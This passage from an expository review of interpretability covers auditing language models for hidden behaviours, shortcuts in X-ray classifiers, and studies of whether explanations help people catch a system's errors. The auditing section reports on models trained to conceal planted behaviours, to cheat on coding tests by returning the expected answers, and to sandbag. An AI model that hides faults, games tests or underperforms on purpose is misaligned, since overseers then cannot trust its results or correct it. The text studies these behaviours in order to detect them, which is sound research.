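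The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run, it could chat with the target and use one additional tool before submitting ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if a grader model judged any guess to be right. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of target model and tool. The table shows some of the overall results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
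|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply whose opening words are fixed, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

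The three best tools were black-box techniques in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results. These techniques gave no improvement when the agent had to write its own prompts.

White-box tools helped only on the easiest models, which had learned the planted behaviour from documents and had the less effective training in concealment. They raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. They lowered success by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the more effective concealment training. Part of this difference may be because the researchers developed their tools on 12 of the models, all with the less effective training. No tool of any kind raised success by more than 2.1 points over chat alone on the hardest models, which had learned the behaviour from conversations and had the more effective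 concealment training.

A run counts as a success if any one of the agent's ten guesses is right, so an agent that guesses flattery for every model will sometimes succeed. The natural baseline is the original Llama, which has no planted behaviour. If the agent guesses flattery in 30% of runs on the original and 35% of runs on the trained model, the difference is weak evidence that it detected the planted behaviour.

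Sheshadri and colleagues found that several tools could reveal relevant evidence without improving the agent's results. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers expected by the tests. The SAE displayed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. In two thirds of the runs where the raw-text tool was available, the agent never called it. Steering the target towards honesty often made it claim faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on them.

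A researcher who already knows the answer can easily see why a feature about programming formats is relevant, but the agent has to choose that feature from many others and think of the right experiment. Showing that a tool's output contains a clue is therefore not enough to validate the tool for auditing.

Some agents did use white-box evidence well. One group of models was sceptical about regulating AI, but only when discussing specific legislation. On one such model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. It succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools that used a helper model. More capable agents may make better use of noisy tools, so the ranking of the tools could change.

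### Do planted behaviours resemble real faults?

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, interpretable part of its representations. *Diff Mining* (2026) finds traces of such training by comparing the scores that a model assigns to possible next words before and after fine-tuning. On a model with the 52 reward-model biases, the method recovered words linked to individual biases, such as "Kotlin" and "chocolate", and the word "AI", which pointed to their common theme. It might not produce such a short list of revealing words for a fault that developed gradually, along with thousands of useful abilities.

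A tool may also miss a real fault because the model does not represent the concept the tool looks for. *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* discusses a game with models trained to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and warns that a real sandbagging model might not represent itself as sandbagging. An auditor who searched its activations for signs of deliberate failure could then find none, even though the model was hiding its abilities.

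In another respect, planted behaviours may be harder to find. The researchers in these games trained their models not to disclose the behaviours, which many of the models had readily disclosed before that training. A fault that a model hasn't been trained to hide might show up in ordinary conversation.

Karvonen and colleagues' negative result on behaviours from realistic conversations is the most direct evidence that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to other behaviours. However, they tested predicting the effect of a changed prompt, which is a different task from discovering a behaviour.

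Published games also become less useful with time, because an auditor may already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues released their replica and its training documents in December 2025, and later language models may have been trained on them. New behaviours that researchers keep private are safer. Before using a published game, researchers can ask the auditing agent to guess the hidden objective without access to the target. If it names reward-model bias in 5 of 20 attempts, the baseline for the real audit is 25%.

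### Interpreting a clean audit

An audit is clean if it finds no fault, but this may mean that the investigators missed one. How reassuring a clean audit is depends on its detection rate *d*, the chance that it finds a fault that is there, and its false-alarm rate *f*, the chance that it reports a fault in a benign model. If the probability of a fault was *p* before the audit, then afterwards it is

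*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the bank's language model has a hidden preference. The table uses detection rates from AuditBench and assumes no false alarms.

| Assumed detection rate | Source of the rate | Chance of a fault after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 86.6% | Best tool on the easiest models | 1.5% |
| 58.0% | Best tool on all 56 models | 4.5% |
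| 22.2% | Average tool on the hardest models | 8.0% |
| 0% | A fault the tools can't find | 10% |

With the average tool on the hardest models, a clean audit barely changes the estimate. Even 22.2% may be too high for a real audit. In AuditBench, one correct guess among ten counts as a detection, but a real auditor has to recognise which guess deserves attention. False alarms also make a clean result somewhat less reassuring. If the audit flagged 30% of benign models as well, the 4.5% would rise to 6.3%.

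Repeating an audit helps less if every run misses the same type of fault. Suppose the probability of a fault is 10% before the audit. If each run independently had a 50% chance of detecting the fault, four clean runs would reduce that probability to 0.7%. But if the 50% is an average over two equally likely types of fault, one that the audit always finds and one that it never finds, the first clean run reduces the probability to 5.3% and further runs don't reduce it at all. Detection rates in AuditBench vary widely by behaviour. With chat alone, the agent identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and undue deference to users in only 17 of 64. An auditor should therefore report the detection rate for each type of fault separately, and repeat the audit with different tools as well as with the same one.

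Uncertainty in the detection rate also affects how much a clean audit lowers the probability of a fault. Bricken and colleagues built another agent to search for concerning behaviour, and it found seven of ten planted behaviours. The 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 40% to 89%. At a 40% detection rate, a clean audit would reduce a 10% chance of a fault to 6.3%, compared with 3.2% at the observed 70%.

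The most relevant success rate would come from tests on the bank's own model. The auditor's colleagues could plant several preferences in separate copies, using different kinds of training, and mix these with benign copies and the model the bank plans to use. Suppose the investigators caught nine of ten planted preferences for golf-club members but only two of ten against applicants who write in a second language. Finding nothing in the model the bank plans to use would then be fairly reassuring about the first kind of preference and much less so about the second. It would not show that the model has no hidden preferences. The bank could also include older versions of the model in which staff had discovered real faults, provided the investigators didn't know about those faults. The success rate on these versions would be better evidence of how well the investigators find faults that nobody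 planted, although the sample would include only faults that someone had already found.

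## Whether these measurements can judge the quality of a decision

In a blind audit, the team that planted a preference for golf-club members has already decided that it is a fault, so the investigators don't have to. An auditor who finds something that nobody planted has to judge whether it is a fault, and a faithful account of how the network works is not enough to settle that.

### Outcome, reasons and goal

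Someone who calls a loan decision bad could mean any of three things:

- **Outcome.** The decision turned out badly, for instance because the applicant didn't repay.
- **Reasons.** The information available at the time did not support the decision.
- **Goal.** The decision served an aim that the bank should not have.

A decision can be good in one of these respects and bad in another. Suppose the bank earns £1,000 when an applicant repays a loan and loses £6,000 when an applicant defaults. Lending to someone with a 95% chance of repaying earns 0.95 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 6,000 = £650 on average, so approval is reasonable. One in 20 such applicants will default, and the outcome is then bad even though the reasons were sound. Conversely, the model might approve someone because they mentioned a golf club, and that person might repay. A model could also predict repayment accurately from relevant facts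 and still serve an unacceptable goal, such as finding people who will repay only after years of late fees.

To judge outcomes, the bank needs records of what happened to many applicants, but it doesn't have to look inside the network. The records don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid, unless the bank approves a random sample of them, and refusals are the decisions people are most likely to object to. To judge reasons, the bank has to know what the network responded to, which interpretability can help with. The goal usually depends on what the bank trained the network to predict, although a network can also acquire an aim nobody intended, as a model that exploits its graders might.

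### Why faithfulness can't settle any of them

1. A faithfulness score compares an explanation with a network. Deletion, patching and interchange accuracy all measure whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.
2. None of these calculations uses any information about whether the output was correct, justified or desirable.
3. An accurate account of a bad decision can therefore score as well as an accurate account of a good one.
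4. To tell the two decisions apart, someone has to apply a standard from outside the network, such as repayment records, lending law or the bank's policy.

An extreme case makes this exact. Suppose the loan model approves anyone with a score above zero, and a programmer reverses the sign of the score. The model now approves everyone it used to refuse and refuses everyone it used to approve. In the earlier patching example, the clean, corrupted and patched scores were 3.0, −1.0 and 2.2, and the recovered fraction was 0.80. The reversed model gives −3.0, 1.0 and −2.2, so the recovered fraction is

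(−2.2 − 1.0) / (−3.0 − 1.0) = 0.80

Necessity and sufficiency are also ratios of differences between scores, so they don't change either. The auditor's account of the 12 district units is exactly as faithful as before, even though the bank is now lending to the people least likely to repay.

Readers need their own beliefs about what is relevant to judge a decision from its explanation. For example, if an explanation shows that the model refuses people who fill in the form in capital letters, the decision looks bad only because the reader believes that capitals have nothing to do with repayment. An explanation must still be faithful, because otherwise the auditor would be judging reasons that the network didn't have.

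*When Does an Interpretation Count as Established* (2026) draws on the testing theorist Michael Kane, who argued that validity is a property of a proposed interpretation and use of a score, and that more ambitious claims need more evidence. An interchange accuracy of 90% may be good evidence that the auditor's account describes the network. Using the same score to argue that the refusals were justified is much more ambitious, and the swaps provided no evidence for that claim.

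### Two X-ray classifiers

Suppose a hospital group trains two classifiers to detect pneumonia. The X-rays come from two hospitals, North and South, which use different metal letters to mark the patient's right side. North takes the most serious cases, so 450 of its 500 test images show pneumonia, compared with 50 of South's 500.

Classifier A responds to shadows in the lungs, and it is right for 90% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones. Classifier B responds only to the marker, so it classifies every North patient as ill and every South patient as healthy. This is right for 450 patients at each hospital, so its accuracy is also 90%.

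An attribution method highlights the lungs for classifier A and the marker for classifier B. The auditor swaps the highlighted region between pairs of images that got opposite predictions. Both classifiers change their predictions after every swap, and neither does when the auditor swaps random patches of the same size, so the two explanations are equally faithful.

The auditor then covers the marker on every image. B classifies unmarked images as healthy, so it is right only for the 500 healthy patients. The auditor also tests both classifiers at a third hospital that doesn't use these markers, where 50 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia.

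| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original images | 90% | 90% |
| Predictions that change with the highlighted region | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with the marker covered | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy at the third hospital | 90% | 95% |
| Ill patients found at the third hospital | 45 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

B is more accurate at the third hospital because it labels everyone healthy and most people there are. The choice of outside standard therefore matters too. A finds 45 of the 50 ill patients but raises 95 false alarms, and somebody has to decide that this is better than missing all 50, as B does.

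The marker carries information, since a patient at North has a 90% chance of being ill. But B is a bad diagnostic tool because the doctor already knows which hospital the patient is in and needs new information from the X-ray. The marker would have been a good cue if the group had wanted to predict how many beds each hospital would need.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but that the network's users don't want it to rely on. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found several shortcuts in networks that detect COVID-19. Developers of earlier systems had typically taken positive and negative images from different sources. DeGrave and colleagues copied this approach, using 408 positive images, many from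 figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources would then predict the diagnosis perfectly.

The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem. The gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so it wasn't simply because many Spanish patients had nothing visible on their X-rays.

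Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows, image edges and the diaphragm. To test the markers' influence, the researchers swapped them between one positive and one negative image. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. As controls, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had as large an effect as the marker on the positive image, and the *p*-value implies that only four did on the negative image. This is strong evidence that a marker can change the network's output, but a single pair of images can't show how often that happens.

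The maps and edits showed that the networks relied on the markers and the positions of patients' shoulders, but concluding that this was a fault required knowledge of radiology. For instance, the researchers treated the diaphragm as a likely shortcut because radiologists don't routinely look there for COVID-19. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a shortcut "is not wrong per se". A network might infer from an X-ray that the patient is old and predict a higher chance of COVID-19 because the disease is more common in older patients. That inference is reasonable, but a doctor who assumes that the network detected signs of disease in the lungs would count the patient's age twice.

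Testing at other hospitals doesn't catch every shortcut. In both the American and Spanish datasets, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images, so a network that used this cue would keep some of its accuracy in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of disease. That seems likely, but they didn't measure how much of the half that remained at other hospitals came from shortcuts.

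Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers that each test for one kind of shortcut. The classifiers detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Detecting a shortcut in the data does not show that a trained model uses it, just as a probe's accuracy does not show that a model uses the information the probe detects. The method also cannot rule out shortcuts that nobody thought to test for.

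### Shortcuts nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues had reason to suspect shortcuts from how the datasets were built, and markers and arrows are easy to see. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added artificial cues to images, trained networks that verifiably relied on them, and measured how well explanations would reveal the cue to someone who didn't know what it was. They tested attributions, rankings of the training examples that most influenced a prediction, and methods that measure a network's sensitivity to a given concept.

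None of these worked when the user didn't know the cue in advance, and they did especially badly with cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also gave false alarms, suggesting that a network relied on an artificial cue when it didn't.

Attribution maps probably failed with blur because they only show locations. Suppose a third pneumonia classifier relies on a slight blur that one hospital's scanner adds to the edges of the lungs. Its map highlights the lungs, as classifier A's does, and a radiologist would approve of both. The map may be entirely faithful about which pixels matter, but it doesn't show which property of those pixels matters. The auditor could find out by sharpening and blurring the images, but would have to think of blur first. Concept-based methods have the same limitation if the user has to choose the concepts.

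*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations of networks that have learned a shortcut with explanations of networks that haven't. This is a fair test of whether the explanations contain information about the shortcut. But an auditor usually has no clean copy of the network for comparison, and a statistical difference may be invisible to someone looking at one map at a time. The two results are therefore compatible, because an explanation may contain evidence that the person using it can't recognise, as happened with several tools in AuditBench.

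### Removing an unwanted cue

Sparse features can make some cues easier to recognise, because a label can describe a property as well as a location. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced SHIFT, a method in which a person reads the features that affect a classifier and removes the irrelevant ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, illustrates it with a classifier that should infer people's professions from text but relies on their gender. Suppose that all the doctors in the training texts are men and all the nurses are women. The procedure is then:

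1. Find the SAE features that have a causal effect on the classifier's output.
2. Have a person read them and mark those that are irrelevant to the task, such as a feature for feminine pronouns.
3. Ablate the marked features.
4. Test the classifier on texts about female doctors and male nurses.

Marks and colleagues report that removing the features a person judged irrelevant improved their classifier's generalisation. This is better evidence than a faithfulness score, because the test measures whether the classifier improved at the task its users wanted.

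The judgement happens in step 2. The circuit contains features for pronouns and features for medical work, and both affect the output. Nothing in the circuit shows that using the pronoun features is illegitimate, and a translation model would need the same features to choose the right pronoun. The original test data in this example can't show it either, because gender and profession predict each other perfectly there.

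SHIFT is attractive because an auditor can choose the features without a labelled set of female doctors, although checking the result requires one. Its main weakness is that the person choosing features relies on their labels, which often failed the removal test in the Pythia experiments. As with any ablation, removing a feature may also delete legitimate information. The auditor should compare SHIFT with ablating equally active features chosen at random, and with a simple probe direction for gender.

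### When the network is better than its judges

A radiologist can criticise a network for relying on the diaphragm because radiologists know what COVID-19 looks like on an X-ray. Such criticism is less reliable when the network is better at the task than the people judging it, since a reason that looks wrong may be one they haven't understood.

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and is stronger than any human player. An earlier paper, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, showed that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't have and tried to teach these concepts to grandmasters.

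AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a direction *v* in the activations that is more strongly present in the chosen continuation than in weaker ones. They found it by solving

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v*·*z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

where *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activations along the chosen and the weaker continuations. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁ keeps most entries of *v* at zero. For concepts that a plan avoids, the inequality goes the other way.

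The researchers then filtered these directions for two properties:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on less than 20% of the positions for a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, and compared the result with training on random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- **Novelty.** They tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from activations on AlphaZero's games and from activations on human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%.

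Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each worked on puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase, and was not told which concept a puzzle belonged to. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
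|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The published table gives the last score as 7 of 15, but the 6% improvement printed beside it and the study's design both fit a score out of 16. The total rose from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 52. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

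The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the standard error appears to be wrong. For eight gains, three ties and two losses to total 11 puzzles, it must be at least 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, compared with 7 using the published figure. This is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker.

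The study also had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the new puzzles may have been easier, or that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. They addressed a similar problem in the teachability test by also training the weaker network on random positions. A second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions would have been an equivalent control group.

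This study counts an answer as correct if it matches AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. Agreement is valuable because AlphaZero meets an outside standard, winning games against strong opponents. Expert opinion would have been a worse standard. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop directly to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn exposes Black's king and makes a later queen sacrifice work, though the extra bishop move looks like a waste of time. Without the pawn advance, the same sacrifice loses. Anyone can check this by playing out both versions, even if they would never have found AlphaZero's move.

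Chess is an unusually favourable case because the rules fix the goal and every game has a result. Even so, the researchers found the concepts hard to put into words and taught them by example, so the experiment is little evidence of whether people could judge AlphaZero's reasons from a written explanation. A bank with a model that predicts repayment better than its loan officers would have more difficulty. Officers might object that a recent change of employer shouldn't count against an applicant, and the bank could check this against repayment records, but only for the people it lent to and only after several years. Even if the cue did help predict repayment, that wouldn't show that the bank ought to use it.

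### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability could be a richer way to evaluate models than scores on benchmarks. It could help people fix a known problem, detect a faulty mechanism behind a plausible output, and predict failures before they happen. To do this, its claims would have to meet three criteria:

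- **Falsifiable.** A test or intervention could prove the claim wrong.
- **Reproducible.** The same mechanism turns up on repeated runs and under changed conditions.
- **Predictive.** The claim specifies what will happen on inputs that nobody has tried.

The researchers rate four families of methods on these criteria and conclude that none meets all three. These ratings are their own judgements rather than measurements.

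| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model makes its decision using only concepts that experts chose in advance. Attention here means treating the weights a model gives to different words as an explanation.

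Lee and colleagues' main example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that leads the model to write "el" could then represent "doctor" or "male", and either interpretation would fit all the data. Only new inputs, such as a sentence about a female doctor, can distinguish the two interpretations. For this reason, they call falsifiability and reproducibility necessary but not sufficient for acting on an interpretation, and also rely on prediction.

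This is a sound way to establish what a mechanism does, but the result doesn't necessarily evaluate the decision. Suppose an auditor claims that classifier B labels an image ill when it has North's marker. The auditor can try to falsify the claim by swapping markers, reproduce it on new images from the same hospitals, and use it to predict that B will find none of the 50 ill patients at the third hospital. The claim that classifier A relies on lung shadows can meet all three criteria equally well, so the criteria don't show which classifier is better. A is the better diagnostic tool because the hospital group wants to find ill patients, which is not a fact about either network.

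In the translation example too, somebody still has to decide that a translator shouldn't infer gender from profession, even once new inputs show that the neuron responds to "doctor". Lee and colleagues mention regulations that ban the use of protected characteristics, which would be one standard for that decision. In the clearest success they cite, a model for knee X-rays improved after medical experts corrected the concepts it had predicted, so the experts supplied the standard.

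The strongest argument for these measurements concerns cases where nobody has yet chosen a standard. An interpretation could show that a model represents gender and profession in overlapping ways, and prompt researchers to test sentences about female doctors that they would otherwise have left out. This is useful because people can't apply a standard to a behaviour they don't know about. But the same analysis would also turn up many harmless overlaps, and deciding which ones to test already requires a view of what would count as a failure.

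The auditor's finding about postcodes could meet all three criteria. Suppose the account predicts that changing the employer's district will turn 60 of 1,000 refusals into approvals, and a fresh sample confirms it. The bank might reply that applicants from those districts default more often. If its repayment records show this, the network has learned a cue that does predict repayment, and a better measurement of the circuit won't settle the dispute. The auditor's case rests on the bank's decision, before it trained the network, to leave postcodes off the form.

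## Whether explanations help people catch a system's errors

Suppose the bank accepts the auditor's case about postcodes and asks its loan officers to overturn refusals that break the bank's own rules. The officers see the model's recommendation on each application, and the bank is deciding whether to show them an explanation as well. A faithful explanation might make no difference, and a merely plausible one could persuade an officer to accept a bad recommendation. The bank can only find out whether explanations help its officers catch errors by running an experiment on people.

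The main danger is overreliance, which means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong. Underreliance is the opposite mistake of rejecting advice that is right.

### Running the experiment

1. Collect cases with known answers, including some that the system gets wrong.
2. Randomly assign people to decide alone, with the system's advice, or with the advice and an explanation.
3. Record how often each group accepts right advice and how often it accepts wrong advice, and report the two rates separately.

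The group that decides without advice shows how many of the mistakes people would have made anyway. If officers accept 60% of wrong advice, but officers working alone make the same mistakes on 45% of those files, the advice accounts for 15 of the 60 percentage points.

In some experiments, all the advice people receive is correct. This was true of the diagnostic advice in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, which acknowledges the limitation. Such a design can measure underreliance but not overreliance, so anything that makes people trust the advice more will look like an improvement.

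The order of the conditions also matters. A review of medical imaging studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an attribution map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. Because the map always came last, even a significant gain could have come from practice.

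A fourth group could receive fake explanations, which would play the same role as a null model. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes how researchers made them for an insulin-dosing system by shuffling the contributions that the explanation assigned to different facts about the patient. They didn't tell the doctors. If fake explanations raise acceptance as much as real ones, people are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

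### When trust rises and accuracy falls

Suppose the loan model's recommendation is right in 85 of 100 cases. There are only two choices, so an officer who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right decision. Without explanations, the officers accept 95% of right recommendations and 60% of wrong ones. With explanations, these rates rise to 98% and 80%.

| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
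|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 0.95 × 85 = 80.75 | 0.98 × 85 = 83.3 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 0.40 × 15 = 6 | 0.20 × 15 = 3 |
| Correct decisions per 100 | 86.75 | 86.3 |

The officers now catch half as many errors as before, and their accuracy is slightly lower. Accepting every recommendation would give 85 correct decisions, so their review now adds only 1.3. A researcher who measured trust would still report a success, because the officers accept 95% of all recommendations, up from 90%.

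If *p* is the share of advice that is right, *a* the share of right advice that people accept and *b* the share of wrong advice that they accept, then

accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

When *p* is 0.85, a 20-point rise in *b* cancels out a rise of about 3.5 points in *a*. The explanations raised *a* by only 3 points, so accuracy fell. If the model had been right in 90 of 100 cases, the same changes in *a* and *b* would have raised accuracy from 89.5% to 90.2%. Whether explanations appear to help therefore depends partly on how accurate the system is.

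People's decisions can even become much more accurate while they get worse at spotting the system's errors. Suppose the system is right in 85 of 100 cases, and more sceptical officers accept 80% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice. They make 75.5 correct decisions. If explanations raise these rates to 95% and 85%, the officers make 83 correct decisions but catch only 15% of the system's errors, down from 50%. They do better because they more often follow the advice of a system that is usually right.

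### Seeing inside a simple model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people notice a model's mistakes more easily when they can see exactly how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people predicted the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and added up the results. Some people saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions made the same prediction for almost every apartment in the test.

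The study included apartments that the model overpriced. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms the apartment had, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high.

In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output best. But people who saw the weights of either model corrected its price for the three-bathroom apartment less than people who saw no weights. The second experiment found the same result with prices closer to the American average. On ordinary apartments, people followed the two-feature model with visible weights no more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden weights, although they would have done better on average by copying the model.

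The remaining experiments help explain why. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and showing the weights no longer made a significant difference on the unusual apartments. In the fourth, some people were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who weren't warned, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less than people who didn't, but among those who were warned, the difference was not significant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself.

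That explanation fits the results, though the warning may have reduced the effect without removing it. For the more extreme of two unusual apartments, the difference was still in the same direction (*p* = 0.10). The participants were also members of the public who were paid a fixed amount regardless of accuracy, so they had little reason to study the weights carefully.

### Explanations and confidence scores

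A system can also show its confidence, an estimate of the probability that its advice is right. People can read this in a second, so an explanation should help them more than the confidence alone does. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this with 1,626 online workers in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. Many earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but the systems in those studies were more accurate than the people, and would have done better alone than the people did with their help. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the system was about as accurate as a person.

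In two of the tasks, people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and the explanations highlighted influential words. In the third, they answered questions from an American law school admission test, and the explanations were short written arguments. Each condition had around 100 people, who earned bonuses for accuracy.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. People who saw the system's advice and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. The advice itself was useful, since people who received it beat both the system and people working alone on all three tasks.

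On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the advice was right but less accurate when it was wrong, a difference the overall scores don't show. On the book reviews, it made them 5% more accurate when the advice was wrong. The researchers suggest that people found most of the system's mistakes on books obvious and may have learned to rely on it less.

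In one study, researchers tried to discourage people from blindly accepting a system's answers by showing the case for its second most likely answer whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with the system less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. People who doubt the system's advice still need to be able to work out the right answer themselves.

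People's opinions were a poor guide to what helped them. On the beer reviews, 70% found the system's assistance useful when it included highlighted phrases that a person had chosen, compared with 57% when it showed only confidence, but the highlights didn't clearly improve accuracy. Explanations added little to a confidence score, which is much easier to produce. The experiment had no group that saw advice without confidence, so it doesn't show whether explanations would help on their own.

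### Doctors and a biased model

Professionals might do better than online workers because they know which reasons make sense. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their X-rays and test results. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be causes. They diagnosed two patients without help and six with a model's predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased the model for three of those six. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions.

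| | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its explanation, a heatmap of the X-ray, highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. This was evidence of the fault, but to use it, the clinicians had to realise that the model was estimating the patient's age from the bones, and that this was a bad reason to diagnose pneumonia.

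Heatmap explanations recovered 2.3 points of the accuracy clinicians lost to the biased model, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The result is compatible with no benefit or with recovering more than half of the loss, but not with recovering all of it.

Bad advice also lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than good advice raised it. If the averages are accurate, the model without explanations would lower clinicians' accuracy overall if more than about one in five predictions came from the biased version. With explanations, that threshold would be about one in three, but the comparison is very rough because the difference between the groups is uncertain.

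### Averages over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference on average.

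Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, the AI was right 73% of the time both at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People identified 81% of birds correctly on their own and 90% with the AI's help. On the hotel reviews, they scored only 55% on their own and 69% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is a problem for oversight, because the systems people most want to use often outperform their overseers.

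Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone later updated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). AI agents found the studies and extracted data from 420 papers, and the researchers checked small samples of this work. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

The update did find that people improved more on their own performance when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002), but the researchers call this analysis exploratory. Studies with explanations may differ from the others in several ways, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of factors they tested. The sceptical officers are another reason for caution, because they did better with explanations than without them only by accepting more advice of every kind. The paper doesn't describe a matching gain over the better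 of the person and the AI.

### Making errors cheaper to find

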